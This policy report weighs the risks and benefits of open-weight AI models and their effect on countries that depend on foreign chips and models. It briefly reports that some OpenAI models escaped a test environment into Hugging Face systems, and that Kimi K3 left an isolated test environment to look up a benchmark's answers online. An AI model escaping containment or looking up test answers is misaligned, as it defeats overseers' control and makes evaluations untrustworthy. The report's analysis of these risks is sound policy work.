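
The letter gives no figures for what open weights add to the economy. The best figures on this come from AISI, which paired open-weight models with older closed models of similar ability and compared their costs on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

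These savings are large, but they come from hacking tests, and a business might not save as much on its own work. The closed models in the comparison were also several months old. The benefit of a release should be measured at the margin too, by comparing the new model with the cheapest existing model, open or closed, that can do the job. Low prices help attackers as much as anyone else. A long simulated intrusion cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

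The argument about competition is plausible because several companies can sell the same open-weight model and can compete only on price and service. Moonshot's K3, for example, had seven sellers on its release day, although the market is not completely open because the licence sets terms for large resellers. Some of the low price may also come from copying. If a developer saved money by distilling a competitor's model, customers benefit now, but the competitor has less reason to fund the next advance.

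The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and asks the government to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei agrees with that remedy, although his company has accused Chinese developers of large-scale copying.

### Control and single points of failure

The claims about control have much better evidence. When Anthropic had to shut down two models in June 2026, customers such as Legion LegalTech lost access overnight. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model of similar quality could have carried on. Suppliers also change the terms of use by choice. On 8 December Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude for code-breaking, as Martin reported. The ban may well be a sensible precaution, but it also affects honest researchers who look for weak codes so that others can replace them.

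Open-weight models can create single points of failure of their own. If thousands of companies build on the same model, they all inherit any hidden flaw in it, and the developer can't repair their copies. An attacker can also study the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave, then use those inputs against every company that runs it. A wide choice of models reduces both dangers, whether the models are open or closed.

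The letter is right that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the environment was isolated. They blame poor containment by people rather than any intention by the models. Rules on who may download a model would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the weights.

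### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The same incident is the best evidence that open weights help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, although doing so took considerable effort, according to The Decoder. Defenders often need a model to read malicious code or reproduce an attack. A closed model's safeguards may block these requests because they look the same as an attacker's. Running an open-weight model on the defender's own computers avoids this problem and keeps details of the break-in private.

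Defenders can also examine their own source code, which attackers often can't, and search for flaws before releasing a product. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check older software that gets little attention.

But an attacker needs only one way in, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get every user to install it. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but it does less to speed up installation, which often depends on budgets and on when a machine can be switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, open weights help well-run companies and harm those that are slow to repair their systems. The overall effect could be good or bad, and neither the letter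 nor Amodei's reply includes data to settle the question.

Researchers need a model's weights for certain kinds of safety research, and AISI does some of this work itself. Their findings can make later models safer, including closed ones. They do much less to make the published model safe, because a user who wants to do harm can remove its safeguards.

### Biology

Amodei's strongest disagreement with the letter concerns biology, which the letter doesn't mention. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A software fix can go out in hours, but a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it can reach billions of people.

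The argument about defence is convincing, but the assumption about attack is less certain, because growing and altering a virus takes laboratory skill and much trial and error as well as knowledge. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a model that only gives written advice adds little, though one that can guide a novice through each failed experiment may add a great deal. Results from hacking can't settle this question, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests.

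Even a small marginal risk could matter. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000, and such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives a year for as long as people kept copies of the model. Nobody knows the real probability, so the practical dispute is about who has to prove what. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable where harm comes in small amounts and developers can respond to it, but it is a bad rule for a pandemic, which would have to happen before the harm was demonstrated, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

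### Military uses of open-weight models

Armed forces have reasons of their own to want open-weight models. They can run one on a network not connected to the internet, retrain it on secret data and keep the same version for as long as they need it. The developer can't see their requests or refuse them. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A developer that releases an open-weight model under a permissive licence can't restrict its use in this way. Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, signed the industry letter, which notes that the US military already relies on open-source software.

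A rival's armed forces can download the same open-weight model, so it mainly helps the side that has more chips or adapts it better. The United States currently has far more chips. A downloaded model could also contain hidden instructions, and a buyer can't check the training data from the weights alone. An American commander would therefore have good reason to avoid Chinese models, even though they are the strongest open-weight ones. This supports the letter's request that Washington encourage American developers to publish weights, but it doesn't show that they should publish the weights of their most capable models.

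Amodei thinks openness matters little to the military contest. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. A shortage of chips might hinder the development of such a model, but a rule about publishing weights would not.

### Removing dangerous training material

A developer can try to release a model that is useful but has learned less about causing harm. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026. During training, the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, where a model learns by practice. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1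 Pro*).

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the published version solved 81.0 per cent and the original K3 solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

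The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the score still rose by 47.7 points over K3, compared with the 57.2 points it would have risen otherwise, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as finding and fixing an ordinary bug, so a developer can't remove much hacking ability without making the model worse at programming. The method may work better for biology if the most dangerous knowledge in that field is in a few specialised papers. A user could also retrain K3.1 Pro on security material, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much that would cost.

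Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models have safeguards and K3.1 Pro doesn't refuse to hack, so to judge marginal risk it should be compared with other open-weight models instead. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own test, so on that measure K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing new. On the longer simulated intrusions, however, AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. The release probably added little for attackers who want to exploit a single known flaw, but more for those who want to automate a whole break-in.

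Developers may soon face legal limits on this as well. AsiaOne reported that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. The draft could affect Chinese open-weight models if officials decide that a general model with strong hacking skills counts as such a tool. The US government has no comparable power over what Moonshot publishes.

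### Testing before release

Amodei wants governments to require tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks are dangers from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He would use the test results to determine whether open-weight models are more dangerous. The industry letter also favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but it warns against premature restrictions and does not ask for mandatory tests. The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether a developer may release a model that fails a test.

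The K3 test shows that governments can examine a foreign model before its weights are released. But AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and those tests covered only hacking. Neither body had the power to delay the release. In August, after the weights were public, K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts.

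A test before release is also more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. People who download a model can use more computing power on each attempt, give the model better tools and retrain it, and they have years to do so. Testers of open-weight models should therefore leave a wide safety margin and retrain the model themselves to see what an attacker could get from it.

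Mandatory testing would also have to include China, since the strongest open-weight models come from there. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Cooperation seems less realistic on hacking, because both governments have their own interest in it. Until there is an agreement, an American requirement would cover only the weaker open-weight models.

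### Early access for defenders

Another compromise is to let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It instead gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, although early comparisons could fail to show this because many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

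If open-weight models take about five months to catch up, the programme gives the chosen organisations roughly that long to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. The benefit depends on how quickly the organisations can make repairs. For example, if they find 1,000 serious flaws a month but can fix only 600, 2,000 will remain open after five months, and attackers with a newly published model can start looking for them.

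Early access also favours organisations that the developer knows and trusts. Makers of operating systems are an obvious choice because their fixes protect billions of users. A town council with old software is unlikely to be invited, and in June the Commerce Department's order also temporarily shut out the foreign participants. An open release gives all of these defenders access, but also every attacker at the same time.

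An open-weight developer could combine the two approaches by giving defenders the model first and publishing the weights some months later. Moonshot already has a short delay, having offered K3.1 Pro online for 12 days before the planned release of its weights. A longer delay would give defenders more time, and Moonshot could earn money from hosting the model in the meantime. But it would also give DeepSeek or another competitor the chance to publish first and win over waiting developers.

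## What do restrictions mean for countries that depend on others' chips and models?

Most countries build neither frontier models nor advanced AI chips, so they depend on decisions made by the US and Chinese governments and a few companies. They can lose access to a hosted model overnight, as American allies learned in June 2026. A ban on chip sales takes longer to do harm, because the chips a country already has keep working for years. Almost none of these countries can become fully independent, but for a moderate sum they can keep their most important work going if they are cut off.

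### The June switch-off, seen from abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or contractual remedy when Anthropic disabled the models. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations, and those operations stopped mid-task. Buying through a large cloud company didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier, so the cloud platforms lost the models too. The usual plans for a supplier's failure did not cover a supplier that could still operate but was legally required to stop serving its customers.

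The direct harm was limited because Fable 5 came back in less than three weeks and customers could use other American models in the meantime. Allied governments had more reason to worry about how Washington had acted, since it had published no criteria and at first made no exception for them. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

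Competitors used the episode in their advertising. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order, but training a model takes longer than a day, so the order can have affected little more than their timing and marketing.

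### Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

The chip rule of November 2026 put Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil in a similar position, because buyers there now need an American licence for advanced chips.

Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Two days after Washington announced the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026)). By 1 December, Johari was telling parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they didn't know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington for the importers'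 names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry. But he said Malaysia would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The condition on American companies applies to chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November rule applies to chips entering data centres, so the two governments seem to be negotiating about more than that rule.

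Singapore's government asked for "trusted access" to US chips for legitimate businesses, Ng reported in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies were using the chips. He said Singapore would not enforce other countries' export controls but would make sure that businesses there complied with them, though it's hard to see much difference in practice. A US official replied that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

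Singapore's home affairs ministry also complains that American investigators did little to help its inquiries into suspected chip diversion, despite repeated requests. Both governments are therefore under pressure to police a trade for which Americans hold most of the sales records. The United States could easily fix this by sharing the names of buyers.

The rule could affect the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres it encourages through an incentive scheme called Redata (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). The government said it was assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026).

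The exemption for American companies may matter more to these countries than the licences. Investors will probably prefer a company that can build without waiting for a licence. That makes it harder for a country to own the machines its AI runs on, which is the first thing most plans for independence require.

### What can a country afford?

Sovereign AI means a country's ability to run or build AI without another state's permission. Building it at the frontier is too expensive for almost every country. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that caught up would have to spend several times as much the next year to keep up. It would also need experienced researchers, and could not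 simply hire them. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China, which together control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power.

The cost of matching older models falls just as quickly. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined government can therefore have a good model of its own if it accepts one that lags behind the best.

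Woodward and Rogoyski recommend spending on several partial forms of independence instead:

| What the country gets | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another state withdrawing a model |
| National control of data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive data |
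| Open-weight models retrained for national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the world market |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or operate a model |

The first row is the most important, and $100 million is a realistic sum for the purpose. The cluster price above implies $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so that sum buys 2,000 to 3,300 chips. If each copy of Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips and serves 200 users, as in the earlier example, those chips could serve 25,000 to 41,000 people at once. That is enough for ministries, hospitals and power companies to keep their most important systems running, but far too little for a whole economy.

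The United Kingdom shows how far a rich country can get by building its own computing capacity and models. It has strong researchers but doesn't control a frontier laboratory, since Google DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building a national open-weight model. But the country's best AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users also lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with users everywhere else.

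Higher spending on AI has often brought countries closer to Washington. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has its own open-weight Falcon models. It also accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for an American framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. More broadly, about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

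Countries that can't afford much computing power alone can share it. In 2026 India set up a supercomputer with American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates. Sharing lowers the cost for each country, but the partners have to agree on who gets to use the machine when they all need it, as they would immediately if their access to foreign chips or models were suddenly cut off.

### Europe's gigafactories

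The European Union has the largest plan for pooled capacity. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026). A blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

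Thirty billion euros is about €4.3 billion per site, which is consistent with the 100,000 chips per site that the EU aimed for in an earlier version of the plan. Seven such sites would have 700,000 chips, compared with about 550,000 already in Colossus 2, a single American data centre in Tennessee. If the European chips were Nvidia Blackwells, they would equal about 1.6 million H100s, or 9 per cent of the 17.1 million that Stanford counted worldwide in its 2026 report. The world total will be much higher by 2030, so the gigafactories alone would fall far short of the 15 per cent target. Private companies would have to build most of the rest, and American companies are best able to do that.

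The gigafactories would still give Europe some independence. At the speeds assumed in the earlier training example, one site could repeat Grok 4's training run, one of the largest known, in about two months. European developers could therefore train a capable model, though it would not match the newest American ones, and governments could run it without anyone's permission.

But the chips are imported, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. If Washington stopped chip sales, the gigafactories would keep running on their existing chips but fall behind. The speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, and at that rate the newest would be more than four times as fast as Europe's after three years. Europe would have time to respond, unlike Anthropic's customers in June.

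### How much is a guarantee worth?

Data centres at home don't give a country access to the newest American models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Governments already make similar arrangements for energy and defence supplies.

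This is the weakest part of their strategy. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI offers little protection against an order the company must obey. A promise from the US government would be better, but governments rarely give up the right to act on national security grounds, as Washington did in June. Their own historical example also counts against them. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances "are never fully credible".

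A guarantee is easier to believe if the customer can retaliate. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths in negotiations, but most countries have nothing comparable. Even the Dutch would find it awkward to withhold lithography machines, because that would hurt TSMC and everyone who buys its chips. The threat of retaliation might deter a long embargo, but it would do little against a sudden order that ends within weeks.

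Advance notice is a more realistic request. The November chip rule gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, while the June letter gave Anthropic's customers no notice. In 90 days, a hospital or bank could switch to another model in an orderly way if it had one ready. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback and test the switch regularly. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells the government's security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

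### Open-weight models as insurance

A downloaded model is the one part of this strategy that no foreign government can switch off. But the best ones are Chinese, and a government that worries about American control may not want to run its tax office on a Chinese model whose training data it can't check. The United States may also press it not to, since the Emirates have already had to accept limits on working with China. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if such conditions spread, a country's main supplier and its fallback could both depend on decisions in Washington. They recommend that countries store the weights domestically, because a website or hosting company might have to remove them.

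Hardware is another weakness, because Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3, four times as many as the smallest setup described earlier. A country that has the model file but not the hardware would have to rent chips, quite possibly from an American cloud company. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would push middle-tier countries towards open models as an "escape hatch", but a country that imports all its chips would still depend on foreign suppliers to run those models.

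Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on its Chinese supplier and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that free weights could likewise draw countries into the rest of China's technology. The danger is smaller with models than with telephone equipment, because a user can replace Kimi K3 by downloading another model. But it will grow if Chinese companies sell the weights, chips, cloud services and training together, and a poor country might well prefer to buy them that way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to look at how people use these models before deciding what to do about them.

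A stored model also becomes outdated. If no new open models were released, their lag behind closed models would grow from about four months today to about 16 months after a year. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code. It would help less against an attacker using a newer model.

### Will China keep publishing?

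The value of this insurance therefore depends partly on Beijing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness", which many foreign readers took as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. He then turned to risk and the need to "ensure security and controllability", as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese law also pairs development with security, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for AI.

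Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect officials to settle on three levels: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

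A draft of 16 October went some way in that direction. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of those whose export it bans or restricts. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence and central government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and software interfaces, and technology already published would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. CNAS saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from openness, in an analysis titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

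The draft is almost the opposite of the American order of June. Washington restricted the use of a hosted model but has not restricted published weights, while Beijing would allow hosted use and require licences to transfer the technology itself. For a dependent country, Beijing's approach protects the less valuable kind of access, because a Chinese company can cut off a hosted customer just as Anthropic did. A company can't cut off access to published weights that way, but the draft exempts only what is already public. The promise of simplified licensing suggests that some future open releases will need permission.

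Some Chinese developers already withhold the weights of their best models. In mid-November Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so officials were evidently still willing to allow the release of a very strong model.

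Chinese start-ups have good reasons to release their models openly. Doing so brings them attention, investors and staff, and it eases the chip shortage because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang add that a public model gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stop open releases, since the state already watches the platforms where people would have to organise. He thinks hacking that harmed Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. K3.1 Pro's results on the British hacking tests make that more plausible than it was in the summer.

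If Chinese releases stopped, the loss would be small at first. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is only slightly weaker than K3.1 Pro, and developers in Europe and the Gulf publish models too. But American companies would face less competition and have less reason to release their weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) urges the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would also help dependent countries, since they would no longer have to rely on China for their fallback.

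### The supplier's dilemma

A state that can cut others off from chips or models has power over them, but each time it uses that power, it gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, describes a choice between guarding a technology and spreading it so widely that the world comes to depend on it. A supplier that wants to do both has to persuade its customers that it will rarely cut them off.

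Suppose a bank would lose $20 million if it went three weeks without its AI model, and a tested fallback costs $1 million a year. The fallback is worth buying if the bank puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 5 per cent. Few customers would have guessed that high before June 2026, but each new cut-off order raises their estimate. With a fallback, the bank would lose much less than $20 million, so threatening a cut-off gives Washington less leverage.

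Customers have not left in large numbers so far. Most national programmes still run on American chips, and many countries have reacted to the restrictions by moving closer to Washington to get better terms. Anwar complained about the November rule but in the same speech accepted part of what the Americans wanted. CSIS expected countries to drift slowly away from American control rather than openly rebel. This happened with GPS. Most people still use it, but Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, so denying other countries the signal would now achieve far less.

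AI chips are harder to replace than a satellite signal because nobody outside the present supply chain can make good ones in quantity, whereas customers can often switch models in days or weeks. The dilemma is therefore sharper for models. Washington could restrict chips for years before many buyers had a real alternative, but a second order like the one in June would send customers straight to existing models, many of them Chinese.

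How a supplier restricts access also matters. Chatham House argues that American chip policy has changed too often for allies to plan around it, and advises like-minded states to spread their digital infrastructure among themselves. A narrow rule with published criteria gives customers in Canada or Japan little reason to leave, because they can see that it doesn't apply to them, whereas an unexplained letter covering every foreigner alarms them all. Publishing its criteria would mean Washington could no longer act without explanation, but it would lose little else.
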